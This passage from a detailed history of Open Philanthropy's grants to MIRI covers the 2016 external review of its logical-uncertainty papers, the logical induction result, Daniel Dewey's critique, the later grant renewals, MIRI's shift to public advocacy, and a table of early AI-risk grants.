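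Soares's other wrong prediction is more serious. He wrote that he would be quite surprised if the reviewers found serious technical flaws or if anyone called the result on delays incorrect. The reviewer did not call the theorem false, and the authors repaired the proof. But an outsider had found a real gap that Soares, a co-author, had not expected. He did better on style, correctly predicting that readers would complain about the paper's failure to use obvious simplifications from the field. Both an outsider and an adviser made that complaint.

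These forecasts make the lukewarm reviews weaker evidence against MIRI than they might seem. Soares believed in the research and still gave the paper on delays a 92 per cent chance of failing to get a "good" review. Even if a sceptic had been certain of that result, it would favour the sceptic's view by a factor of only 1/0.92, or about 1.09. Soares gave an outright bad review a 35 per cent chance, so one could favour the sceptic's view by a factor of up to about 2.9. His forecasts don't settle how much the reviews should count against MIRI, though, since any group could protect itself from criticism by predicting it.

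Before the reviews began, Open Philanthropy also saw part of an email from Yudkowsky. He argued that progress in AI safety mostly looks like people getting clearer about the problem. In his example, people first joke that it might be dangerous to hold an AI's off switch. Then they realise that making an AI indifferent to whether someone uses the switch is an open research problem. Next, someone solves it for an ideal machine with unlimited computing power, and much later someone finds a version that works in practice. Yudkowsky considered the first proposal, by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, a lot of progress even though it failed completely.

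He therefore thought difficulty was a poor measure of value. In his view, a MIRI result that looked hard probably meant that the researchers were still confused and grasping at complicated tools. He expected the techniques that would finally make AI safe to have simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long, and a reviewer who had not spent years on the problem would think, "Oh I could have thought of that."

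By this standard, a paper may have value even if a reviewer could reproduce it in two days. Once someone has stated a problem well, the solution may be easy, and outsiders find it hard to judge how much work went into stating it. But Yudkowsky's account can excuse almost any result, because unimportant ideas are often simple too. Use by other researchers would distinguish the important ideas, and those researchers could adopt MIRI's way of posing a problem even if the original proof was unimpressive.

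### Why MIRI and the advisers disagreed

Soares responded to the reviews in September with 24 numbered comments and conceded a good deal. He thought that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor the paper on delays was very compelling by itself, and that the interesting discovery was how the two related. *Inductive Coherence* gave a way to respect logical relationships, so that the probabilities of the ten possible values of a digit of pi add up to 1. The paper on delays gave a way to learn from frequencies, so that a late digit of pi is judged as likely to be 5 as 3. The simplest methods for these two goals turned out to conflict, and attempts to combine them led to *Logical Induction*.

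The review was poorly suited to detecting this. It treated the two papers as separate results. Each outsider apparently assessed only one paper, since there were eight outsiders and only seven external reviews. A better test would have given both papers to the same people and asked whether the conflict was surprising. MIRI could also have written a paper about the conflict.

Soares traced most of the remaining disagreement to two questions. The first was how hard it would be to make AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and he was much more pessimistic about this than the advisers. The second was whether basic research could change which kind of advanced AI people built first, as the field had once moved from hand-written rules to deep learning. He thought such a change was easier to bring about than the advisers did. Neither he nor the advisers expected the first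 very capable systems to be well understood by default.

Soares considered logical uncertainty so basic because, in a sense, all planning is a problem of logical uncertainty. In principle, an AI system chooses among actions by working out how good the world would be if it took each one. The laws of physics and the state of the world determine the answer, but no system could ever compute it. He found it worrying that nobody knew how to solve this problem even in theory.

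One of Soares's examples involved two identical copies of a program, each of which must decide whether to cooperate with the other or betray it. It seems right for each copy to reason that whichever choice it makes, the other will make too. But the program is deterministic, so it will make only one choice, and the other choice is logically impossible. To compare the two, it has to reason sensibly about something that cannot happen. An adviser had thought that a theory of such "what if" reasoning would help with logical uncertainty, but not the reverse. Soares's example is a good reason to think that a theory of logical uncertainty would also help with "what if" reasoning.

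It is a much weaker reason to expect the theory to make real systems safer. Engineers have built useful planning programs without such a theory, and a complete one might still not explain what goes on inside a particular neural network. Soares's case depends on the claim that AI will be too dangerous to build without principled understanding. None of the reviewed papers was evidence for that claim, so even perfect reviews could not have settled the disagreement.

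### The omitted paper and the limits of the review

Soares had thought of the two papers on logical uncertainty as one result. He listed another paper, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, among MIRI's five best. It concerns whether agents that learn about one another can all start with beliefs that give at least some probability to how the others really behave. He thought it had at least a 40 per cent chance of a good external review, much higher than he gave the others. A selective AI conference had accepted the paper, but Open Philanthropy did not review it.

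Soares later said the paper had failed to meet other criteria that Open Philanthropy had set. One may have been to avoid Christiano's work, and the paper built on an idea he had developed with MIRI researchers. That would be a sensible reason to leave it out, but MIRI did not regard the resulting sample as its most impressive to outsiders. Open Philanthropy nonetheless described the five results as some of MIRI's best "according to MIRI".

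The omission probably made MIRI look less technically able than it was. By Soares's own figures, including this paper would have raised the chance of at least one good review from about 50 to about 70 per cent. But its inclusion would probably not have changed the overall judgement much, because the advisers doubted the relevance of a paper in the review that an expert had praised highly. They would have had similar doubts about another theoretical result from the same agenda.

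MIRI's broader complaint was that reviewers needed far more discussion than they had time for. Soares said that the choice of problem relied on mathematical intuitions that were very hard to pass on. This explanation is much less plausible for Dewey than for an outsider reading one paper, because Dewey already cared about AI risk and remained unconvinced after spending 100 hours on the question. Soares later said that he had answered Dewey's questions poorly until late in the process. Even so, a research group that can't explain its case to a sympathetic specialist in that time has a serious problem with either the case or the explanation.

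Outside reviewers can judge some aspects of early theory quite well. These reviewers found a faulty proof, related work that the authors had missed, and assumptions too strong for practical use. They were much less able to judge whether MIRI was working on the right problems, and Open Philanthropy needed a comparison to assess that. It could have given the same reviewers a few early theoretical papers by other safety researchers, such as CHAI's paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, with the authors' names removed. If the reviewers had found those papers equally easy and equally remote from real systems, their criticisms of MIRI would mostly have applied to early theory in general.

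Some of the advisers' ratings referred to other safety research, including the proposals to the Future of Life Institute, but the advisers worked from memory and knew whose paper they were reading. Their full reasons for doubting the agenda stayed private in 2016. Open Philanthropy promised to publish more, and Dewey gave his own account in an essay the following year.

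## The two MIRI grants, 2016 and 2017

In 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 for MIRI despite the critical review. In October 2017 it recommended another $3.75 million over three years, while its advisers remained mostly sceptical. By the end of 2020 its general support for MIRI had reached $14.6 million.

### Why a sceptical funder gave $500,000

In 2016 MIRI was spending about $2 million a year, had at least $2.4 million in reserve, and expected $1.6 million to $2 million from other donors that year. Soares wanted MIRI to grow, and told Open Philanthropy that he would stop spending extra time on fundraising once it had $3 million to $4 million a year and two years of reserves. That budget would pay for nine core researchers, four to eight supporting researchers and the staff around them. He would put anything more into prizes for solving open problems in AI safety, and had $5 million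 in mind.

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for it to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It decided against this mainly because of the review, but it still had several reasons to give something.

Open Philanthropy's staff were unsure of their verdict on MIRI's research. MIRI had worked on AI risk for years when few others did, so hardly anyone was clearly qualified to judge its work. If the research was better than it looked, support could be very valuable, because traditional funders were less likely to pay for it than for most other safety research.

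A grant might also add people and ideas to a tiny field. Open Philanthropy guessed that safety researchers did the most good at places like the top AI laboratories, and it thought MIRI mostly wasn't drawing people away from them. MIRI's staff also considered a catastrophic accident more likely, and general safety measures harder to build, than other researchers did, which might make them good at finding ways standard approaches could fail.

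MIRI might also improve. Most of its researchers were fairly new, and in May 2016 it had announced a second research agenda, on the safety of systems descended from the machine learning of the day. Open Philanthropy had not reviewed this agenda thoroughly because there was very little work to read. It was unsure what to expect, since only one recent recruit, Jessica Taylor, had much hands-on experience of machine learning.

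Other reasons concerned MIRI's past. MIRI had written about the value alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, and the advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that it deserved some support for this. It had also helped several useful researchers get started and given substantial early support to two organisations that Open Philanthropy now funded, the Center for Applied Rationality and SPARC, a summer programme for mathematically talented teenagers. These benefits would have been hard to predict, so Open Philanthropy thought MIRI might produce others.

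Finally, Open Philanthropy wanted to pay for MIRI's time. GiveWell gave "participation grants" to charities that went through its reviews, and MIRI's senior staff had spent several times as long on this review as those charities usually spent on theirs. Open Philanthropy expected to ask for much more of MIRI's time in future, though it acknowledged that paying for time could not justify the whole $500,000.

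Besides the research, Open Philanthropy's main reservation was how MIRI dealt with other people. It thought MIRI often communicated in an odd and undiplomatic way, and that some MIRI staff had behaved unprofessionally. It believed that, as a result, mainstream AI researchers had often become more dismissive of the alignment problem, or had avoided safety work for fear of being associated with MIRI. This was a serious concern because Open Philanthropy wanted to support MIRI partly for increasing the number of safety researchers.

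### The size of the grant as a signal

Open Philanthropy felt it could make a case for any figure from zero to $1.5 million a year. It chose $500,000 because that sum would "most accurately signal" its attitude, which was that it saw substantial value in MIRI but didn't endorse it enough to meet all its needs. It expected to give similar amounts to academic researchers in the field who were good but not the very best.

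The size of the grant was a poor way to express such a mixed opinion, and Open Philanthropy's long written explanation was much more informative. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest so far, while acknowledging that it was not a full endorsement and that the reviews were generally negative. Other donors had to work out whether to give more or less in response. In MIRI's fundraiser that autumn, 251 donors gave $589,248 towards a basic target of $750,000, although later gifts made up the difference. One MIRI employee worried that donors were relying on Open Philanthropy to fund MIRI, or had taken its grant as a sign that they should give less. Some donors probably gave less simply because they had read the reviews.

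### Which reasons survive if the review was right

If the reviewers were right that Agent Foundations had little to offer, Open Philanthropy's doubt about its own verdict, which was probably its most important reason for the grant, no longer supports it. The argument about the supply of researchers also becomes weaker, because new recruits would do work of little use unless they later moved elsewhere. The argument for diversity holds up better, since a person whose own plan is poor may still be good at finding flaws in other people's plans.

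The hope that MIRI would improve is also still a reason for the grant, because the reviewers had not judged its machine learning agenda, though Open Philanthropy had little evidence that MIRI would be good at that work. Recognising MIRI's early work still makes sense as a kind of prize, which could encourage others to take up unpopular problems. MIRI had certainly earned payment for its time. Open Philanthropy also described MIRI as "shovel-ready", meaning that it already worked on the right cause and could use more money, but this does not show that its work was worth funding.

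These remaining reasons would justify a modest grant, but hardly half a million dollars with a strong chance of renewal. The grant therefore depended heavily on the possibility that the reviewers were wrong. Funding MIRI on that basis was reasonable, given how few people could judge the work. However, MIRI could have survived for more than a year on its reserves alone, so the grant mostly paid for faster growth rather than for keeping MIRI going until better evidence arrived.

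### Logical induction

Some better evidence came in September 2016, when MIRI published its result on logical induction. Garrabrant and four colleagues had found a single condition that covered both goals of the earlier papers, respecting logical relationships and learning from frequencies.

*Logical Induction* treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a statement a probability of 10 per cent, anyone can buy or sell its share for 10 cents. A slow theorem prover publishes new theorems day by day, which settles the bets.

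A trader is a strategy for buying and selling at these prices. It must be efficiently computable, which means that a program can work out the trades for day n in a time bounded by a fixed power of n. Let V(n, W) be the trader's total profit or loss by day n if W is the truth, where W can be any assignment of "true" and "false" that the theorems published so far don't rule out. The trader exploits the market if both of these hold:

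- Its possible losses are limited, so that V(n, W) never falls below some fixed number.
- Its possible gains are unlimited, so that V(n, W) has no upper bound.

A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader can make an unlimited amount of money by trading at its prices while risking only a limited amount.

Many sensible habits of reasoning follow from this condition, because a trader can profit from any reasoner that persistently lacks them. Suppose the shares for the ten possible values of a distant digit of pi cost 90 cents altogether. A trader can buy one of each for a certain profit of 10 cents, because exactly one will pay $1. If the reasoner kept making this mistake for later digits, the profits would grow without limit, so the ten prices must eventually add up to about $1.

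If the reasoner keeps pricing "this digit is 7" at 8 cents, a trader that keeps buying gains about 2 cents a share on average, because about one digit in ten is a 7. The trader limits its risk by never holding more than one unsettled share at a time. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, as long as no fast method can predict the digits better. *Inductive Coherence* had not guaranteed this.

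The condition also prevents a reasoner from becoming certain without proof. Suppose the price of a statement that nobody can ever disprove falls towards zero. A trader can buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, another for at most 12.5 cents, and so on. It can collect as many shares as it likes for no more than $1 in total, and each share might still pay $1. A logical inductor must therefore keep the probability of such a statement from approaching zero.

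Garrabrant and his colleagues gave a program and proved that it meets this condition. They also showed that a logical inductor learns what its own beliefs are and comes to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, while avoiding the usual paradoxes of self-reference. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) gave a shorter account of the result and stressed that such a reasoner can learn that all the statements in some easily generated list are true before its own theorem prover reaches them.

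The theorem has large gaps, most of which "Logical Induction" acknowledges. The program is extremely slow, and nobody can calculate in advance how long its beliefs will take to become good. The guarantees concern only what happens eventually, so the program would still count as a logical inductor if someone replaced its prices for the first million days with nonsense. The program also doesn't decide which questions are worth thinking about or what to do with the answers. The theorem is about beliefs, so it doesn't show how to give a machine good goals.

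They compared their program with Ray Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction, which no computer can carry out. Solomonoff's basic method of consulting many predictors and rewarding the accurate ones is common in practical statistics, and they hoped logical induction would likewise lead to useful methods. This is a plausible route from theory to practice, but it could take decades. The result is a good answer to the reviewers who had called MIRI's work unimpressive, but not to the advisers who doubted that such work would make AI safer.

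### Dewey's essay on highly reliable agent design

Dewey, the programme officer for AI, addressed that doubt in a July 2017 essay on "highly reliable agent design", the part of Agent Foundations that Open Philanthropy had reviewed. He described the aim of this research as a complete and principled account of how an AI system should reason and make decisions. Besides logical uncertainty, the research covered how a system can learn about a world that it is part of, how it should make decisions when others can predict them, and how it can trust a successor more powerful than itself.

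Dewey and his colleagues had tried to write down a detailed case for this research without producing one that persuaded them. He settled for a simpler argument:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may be unable to intervene once it is capable enough.
2. Without a satisfying account of how such a system should reason, its designers will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to leave the system catastrophically misaligned.
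4. The designers therefore need to understand what they are doing, starting with that account.

He found this appealing as a case for basic science, and compared it with the work of Maxwell, Einstein and Turing, whose discoveries had uses that nobody could have predicted. He also agreed with MIRI that the existing theories were unsatisfactory. But he doubted that MIRI's research would produce what the argument required, and gave rough probabilities:

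| Dewey's judgement | Probability |
|---|---|
| The research will apply to advanced AI systems | about 25% |
| Mature research of this kind would significantly help people build aligned AI, if they did little other alignment research | about 20% |
| Other research, especially on learning to reason from people, is more promising | about 75% |
| Mature research of this kind would significantly help, given the other work | about 10% |

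His first reason for doubt was that he knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of an ideal reasoner had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a fault in a real AI system. AIXI was the obvious candidate, but he found only that two accomplished machine learning researchers considered it a useful source of inspiration. Much of his 25 per cent came from the possibility that advanced AI would not resemble the systems of 2017.

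Dewey also thought that good basic science should have won over more AI researchers. MIRI's unusual style might explain some of their indifference, but the external reviewers had mostly understood the papers, and researchers had taken up other topics that MIRI proposed, such as how to make a system accept correction. He gave MIRI's decision theory as a counterexample to his own argument, because he believed it was a significant advance in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had adopted it. He blamed poor communication for this, since a few philosophers who had seriously examined the work thought well of it. He knew of no similar group for the research on reasoning.

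Dewey preferred an approach based largely on Christiano's ideas, in which researchers train a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. The system would not need perfect judgement, because even a vague understanding of people is enough for it to infer that its user doesn't want to be killed. A system that is roughly right would ask for guidance and avoid manipulating anyone, and people could then improve it. Dewey admitted that his arguments for this were loose and that little work supported them.

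Dewey's final figure of 10 per cent is higher than simple multiplication would give. If the approach he preferred had a 75 per cent chance of making MIRI's theory unnecessary, independently of everything else, the figure would be 5 per cent (0.2 × 0.25). The higher figure makes sense if the theory could help even when the other approach works, or if it is more likely to succeed when the other approach fails. Dewey also raised his estimates out of respect for MIRI's staff, and thought it would be wrong to give them only a 1 per cent chance of being closer to the truth than he was.

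He concluded that someone should support enough of this research to find out whether it was more important than it seemed. MIRI was already about the right size for that, so he was ambivalent about paying for it to grow. Three months later Open Philanthropy greatly increased its support.

### How MIRI and its supporters replied

Soares called Dewey's argument a decent summary but changed its third step. He worried about early design choices that seem minor but later make a system extremely hard to align. His example was a decision in the early 1970s about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which was still causing security holes more than 40 years later. He didn't think every small bug in an advanced AI would be disastrous. He also thought a careful team with a seriously flawed design would most likely end up with a system that didn't work, or one that was obviously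 misaligned and that they couldn't fix in time.

The example shows that a small early choice can do a lot of damage. But the designers of C could have stored the length of each text instead, as Soares himself noted. They needed to choose more carefully between known methods rather than develop a new theory of computation, so the example is weaker support for MIRI's kind of research. Soares had better examples in the work of Claude Shannon, Alan Turing and Thomas Bayes, whose general theories helped engineers understand what they were building.

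Another commenter suggested that MIRI's theory might have a more modest role, helping with one part of an AI system as temporal logic helps with one part of a program. Programmers use temporal logic to state exactly how several processes should share data, for instance that a process waiting for a file will eventually get it. The logic doesn't describe the whole program, but it makes one difficult part much easier to get right. The suggestion answers Dewey's complaint that a complete description would never fit a real system, though MIRI would still have to find a part that its theory did fit.

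Another objection was that Christiano's approach looked better only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. Christiano agreed that it had been discussed less, but replied that his proposals were concrete enough to criticise and that many of their problems would eventually arise for MIRI as well. His critic also pointed out that all four technical advisers either had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it, and so might have shared a blind spot. Other commenters replied that Christiano had started out on MIRI's approach before changing his mind, and that few people outside MIRI knew its work better. This is a good defence of Christiano but a weaker one of the other three advisers.

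### The renewal of October 2017

Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for increasing its support sooner than it had expected. The main one was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety. The field generally regarded this researcher as outstanding, as did at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable qualifications who was so excited about MIRI's research.

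After weighing the advisers' opinions and arguments, Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of MIRI's research. It was much more confident than before that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", though it still did not believe the research was probably valuable. That chance was enough for a funder that expected most of its projects to fail. Open Philanthropy added that it would not usually make such a large grant on the strength of one review, and that it had also considered MIRI's thoughtfulness, shared values and long history in the field.

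How much one enthusiastic review should count depends on how many people were asked. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 per cent of outstanding researchers would be enthusiastic about logical induction if it was valuable, and 5 per cent if it wasn't. One enthusiastic review from a person chosen in advance would multiply the odds that it was valuable by six. But if Open Philanthropy had asked ten such people and only one was enthusiastic, that would count against the work, because exactly one enthusiast in ten is more likely if the work isn't valuable (about 32 per cent) than if it is (about 12 per cent).

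Open Philanthropy didn't say how many researchers it had approached, and it didn't give the reviewer's name or arguments. The truth was probably somewhere between these two cases. Open Philanthropy had been looking for a qualified enthusiast for some time, which weakens the evidence, but most of the earlier critics had read different and less important papers. The review was good evidence that MIRI could produce technically impressive work, but much weaker evidence that the work would reduce the danger from AI.

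The second reason was that Open Philanthropy had made several more grants on AI risk since 2016, so a large grant to MIRI would no longer look like an outsized endorsement. This is sensible, but it means that part of the difference between $500,000 and a larger grant had been due to appearances rather than MIRI's value.

The new grant was $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the rate of the first and a sixth less than the $1.5 million a year that Open Philanthropy had refused. Because it lasted three years instead of two, its total was $750,000 more than that of the refused grant. Open Philanthropy now aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget, up from about a quarter in 2016. In money terms, it had almost completely reversed its decision within about a year. One sceptic had bet the researcher Carl Shulman $1,000 that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI's research would not be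 more favourable. The sceptic conceded, and Shulman had the money sent to MIRI.

### The condition that lapsed

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had written that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support two or three years later without a stronger case for the research. It said that a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case for the relevance of Agent Foundations, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit could change that. It would face this decision between the autumn of 2018 and the autumn of 2019.

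The 2017 renewal had already committed money until 2020, so the test could only affect additional support. Additional support came in February 2019. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) gives the amount as $2,652,500 over two years, including a top-up that November. It reports no new technical case and says only that Open Philanthropy saw the basic pros and cons much as before.

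A different body had set the amount. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes it as a small group of staff and trusted outside advisers who read and discussed material from the organisations. Each member then voted on how to divide a fixed budget among the organisations, with the option of saving some for later, and Open Philanthropy averaged the votes. If four members voted to give an organisation $1 million and a fifth voted to give it $6 million, it received $2 million. One enthusiastic member could therefore raise a grant considerably, which Open Philanthropy wanted because it hoped to preserve individual judgement.

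The committee was comparing organisations in the effective altruism community rather than deciding whether a particular line of research would make AI safer. Open Philanthropy admitted that it did not understand these organisations well enough to oversee them properly, and that other donors sometimes thought its investigations went deeper than they did. The 2019 grant is therefore a poor substitute for the reassessment that Open Philanthropy had planned in 2016.

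MIRI had also become harder to assess. In 2017 it moved its main effort to new research directions, most of which it kept secret by default. It was trying to find foundations for AI that did not depend on the usual machine learning methods, so this work was not the kind of result Open Philanthropy had hoped for from the machine learning agenda. The committee may have seen private evidence, and the 2017 review of logical induction had partly met the demand for a stronger case. But on the public evidence, Open Philanthropy did not enforce its condition.

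In 2020 the same committee set a much larger grant of $7,703,750, and Open Philanthropy again wrote that the pros and cons were basically unchanged. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) records $6,243,750 of this, and the other $1.46 million was to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Open Philanthropy later ended its partnership with Delo, and other funders replaced the money. MIRI (2020) calculated that, with the rest of the 2019 grant, it would receive $4.38 million a year for two years, roughly 60 per cent of its budget. That was nearly three times the annual sum Open Philanthropy had considered too large in 2016.

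The four grants for general support total $14,606,250. By the end of 2020 Open Philanthropy had committed about two and a half times as much to MIRI as to CHAI. CHAI had received just under $5.8 million by then and would get its large renewal the following month. Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI $150,000 for a programme to retrain people for AI safety work. Good Ventures' *AI Impacts* (2020) lists a further $50,000 that went through MIRI to AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI.

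The 2020 grant appears to have been the last for general support. Open Philanthropy closed the committee in February 2022 and gave its work to two new teams. At least one well-informed critic later believed that MIRI could no longer get money from Open Philanthropy.

### MIRI's verdict on its own research

In December 2020, eight months after MIRI announced its largest grant, Soares wrote that the research begun in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quotes him as unsure whether the cause was the team's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the project to make it their main work. Progress had been too slow, given how soon they thought advanced AI might arrive.

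The project's failure doesn't confirm the 2016 review, because Open Philanthropy's reviewers had read about a different one. MIRI was still working on Agent Foundations. That year Kosoy and a colleague published a revision of the *Optimal Predictors* draft in the *Journal of Applied Logics*. Kosoy had also begun a new theory of how to reason when none of one's hypotheses is true. But much of Open Philanthropy's later money had supported secret research that outsiders couldn't check, and MIRI's leaders had now given up on most of that research.

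The argument about the supply of researchers has held up better. Evan Hubinger, who was at MIRI in 2020, went on to lead alignment work at Anthropic, and his colleague Buck Shlegeris went on to run Redwood Research. MIRI also helped set up a shared office for Redwood and other groups working on AI risk. Hubinger and Shlegeris might well have entered the field without MIRI, but their careers fit what Open Philanthropy had hoped for in 2016, and neither career depends on Agent Foundations being right.

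MIRI (2024) later concluded that alignment research, both its own and the whole field's, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". It had started scaling back its research in late 2020, and in 2023 it began to concentrate on warning governments and the public.

### From research to public advocacy

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, explained the change in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024). MIRI's main goal was now an international agreement to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. It had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public had responded better than MIRI had expected. An article by Yudkowsky had been the most-read page on *Time* magazine's website for a week, and the US Senate majority leader had opened a forum there by asking attendees how likely they thought AI was to cause a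 doomsday. Bourgon still thought such efforts very unlikely to succeed, but he thought every other plan was even less likely to.

In a note in the same announcement, a dissenter at MIRI argued that research remained MIRI's greater strength. The dissenter wanted more technical work on safety standards, aimed at government scientists and decision-makers in the AI laboratories rather than the general public.

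In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the *New York Times* non-fiction list. MIRI's governance team drafted an international agreement to go with it. According to MIRI (2025), members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking, while journalists tended to either call it essential or dismiss it. By then MIRI supported only a small amount of alignment research.

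One of Open Philanthropy's main reservations in 2016 was that MIRI's way of talking would put researchers off the subject, and communication was now one of MIRI's two main activities. A blunt style may suit a popular book better than a conversation with a sceptical computer scientist. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was among the book's prominent supporters, so MIRI's message clearly no longer put off all leading AI researchers. But the evidence that it helped comes largely from MIRI, and a bestseller can alarm many people without changing what any government does.

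MIRI's finances were sound but less secure than before. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and end the year with $10 million in reserve. Its first fundraiser in six years had a target of $6 million. MIRI reported raising 57 per cent of that, with $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Together with the reserve, this was enough for about 20 months at the $8 million budget projected for 2026. MIRI had warned in 2024 that it didn't know how many of the donors who had funded its research would also fund advocacy.

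In 2026 MIRI started a news service called AI StopWatch and published policy memos, including one on China's willingness to cooperate on AI. In January, Representative Brad Sherman held up the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in Congress, according to an anniversary post of the same title (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien 2026). Open Philanthropy had predicted that MIRI might do good in ways that were hard to foresee, and the campaign will be by far the largest example if it succeeds. But most of the advocacy came after the grants had run out, so Open Philanthropy could claim credit only for helping to keep MIRI strong.

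### Deep learning and the advisers' judgement

The advisers' strongest objection to Agent Foundations depended on transformative AI arriving within 20 years through deep learning. MIRI's researchers largely expect advanced AI within that time. In an autumn 2023 poll, their median estimate was that artificial general intelligence would arrive in nine years, or about 2032. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two.

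To illustrate with invented figures, suppose Agent Foundations had a 2 per cent chance of being useful if the advisers' condition held, and a 15 per cent chance otherwise. If the condition was 10 per cent likely in 2016, the overall chance was 13.7 per cent. If it is now 60 per cent likely, the overall chance is 7.2 per cent. The chance has fallen by almost half, even though nobody has found a new flaw in the mathematics. A funder that knew in 2016 how far deep learning would go should have given less weight to the chance that its reviewers were wrong.

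MIRI had hoped that basic research would help change the kind of AI people built, but so far it hasn't. The success of deep learning still doesn't show that MIRI was wrong about the danger. MIRI had feared that companies would build very powerful systems without understanding how they reason, and deep learning produces such systems. Even if the advisers are right that MIRI's theory would not help to control them, MIRI could also be right that nobody else has a reliable way to do it.

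Since 2017, Dewey's preferred approach, training on human examples and approval, has become a normal part of building AI. This supports his view that it would apply to real systems. It is still unknown whether it will pass the harder test of controlling systems much more capable than people.

A long international halt would give theorists more time for work such as Agent Foundations, but Soares and Yudkowsky no longer want people to return to alignment research even then. They think humanity should first find a way to make people more intelligent, for instance by copying human minds into computers, and then leave alignment to those people.

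## The rest of the first portfolio and the OpenAI grant, 2016 to 2017

Between June 2016 and October 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended about $49 million for work on AI risk. CHAI and MIRI together received a fifth of it. More than three-fifths went to OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco that was trying to build transformative AI. The grant gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board.

### Where the money went

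The amounts and dates below come mainly from Good Ventures' *Grants Database*, Open Philanthropy's grant pages, and a list that the GitHub user riceissa (2017) compiled in August 2017.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | George Mason University | $264,525 | Research on future AI scenarios | Strategy |
| August 2016 | CHAI | $5,555,550 | Launch of the centre | Technical research and training |
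| August 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | General support | Technical research |
| November 2016 | Electronic Frontier Foundation | $199,000 | AI work at a digital-rights group | Strategy |
| December 2016 | AI Impacts | $32,000 | General support | Strategy |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30,000,000 | General support, with a board seat | Partnership with a laboratory |
| March 2017 | Future of Humanity Institute | $1,995,425 | General support | Mainly strategy |
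| March 2017 | Distill Prize | $25,000 | Prize for clear explanations of machine learning | Training |
| May 2017 | UCLA School of Law | $1,536,222 | AI governance | Strategy |
| May 2017 | Stanford University | $1,337,600 | Percy Liang's research | Technical research |
| May 2017 | Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms | $2,400,000 | AI safety research | Technical research |
| May 2017 | Future of Life Institute | $100,000 | Mainly to run a call for technical proposals | Technical research |
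| October 2017 | MIRI | $3,750,000 | General support | Technical research |
| 2017 | Berkeley AI Research | about $1.4 million | Safety research | Technical research |

The last figure is an estimate. In *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, Karnofsky gave a total of $6.5 million for three technical grants, and subtracting the MIRI and Stanford grants leaves about $1.4 million for Berkeley AI Research. The table also omits some grants, including one in 2017 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which gave CHAI technical and administrative help because, in Open Philanthropy's experience, universities often find it hard to spend money flexibly on such things. But Karnofsky's totals for the two years add up to about $51 million, so not much is missing.

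CHAI received about 11 per cent of the $49 million and MIRI about 9 per cent. Without the OpenAI grant, the total is about $19 million, of which CHAI received 29 per cent and MIRI 22 per cent, slightly more than half between them.

Excluding the OpenAI grant, about three-quarters of the money went to universities, which fits Karnofsky's aim of making room in academia for technical safety work. The Montreal grant is perhaps the best example after CHAI. Open Philanthropy gave $1.6 million over four years to Yoshua Bengio and his co-investigators at the Université de Montréal, and $800,000 to Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill University. Open Philanthropy (2017) considered Bengio's group one of the world's best deep learning laboratories. The technical advisers thought transformative AI might come from deep learning, and the safety field lacked researchers with that expertise.

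Excluding the OpenAI grant, roughly a fifth of the money, $4 million, went to work on strategy. That includes the whole grant to the Future of Humanity Institute, which could spend it on anything. In *Potential risks from advanced AI*, Dewey defined strategic risks as the risks from how governments, companies and other powerful actors react to the prospect of transformative AI. He thought effective altruists had historically given them less attention.

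None of the 14 grants in the table was mainly for fellowships, although in May 2016 Open Philanthropy had listed "pipeline building", which included fellowships, as one of its main kinds of grant. CHAI and the other university groups would still train students, but usually only those who got into one of a few laboratories. Dewey described growing the field as the strategy. He admitted that nobody could be sure it was the right one, but he liked that it at least gave Open Philanthropy something to measure.

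### The review after one year

When Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in May 2016, it promised to review its progress formally in about a year and to reconsider how its senior staff spent their time. It reported briefly on its progress in early 2017. In *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, Karnofsky counted about $11 million in AI grants, roughly a tenth of all the grants Open Philanthropy had recommended in 2016 outside GiveWell's top charities. He counted a grant once he and Tuna had approved it, so his figure includes the Montreal and Future of Humanity Institute grants, which the databases date to 2017. By his count, CHAI and MIRI received 55 per cent of the first year's AI grant money.

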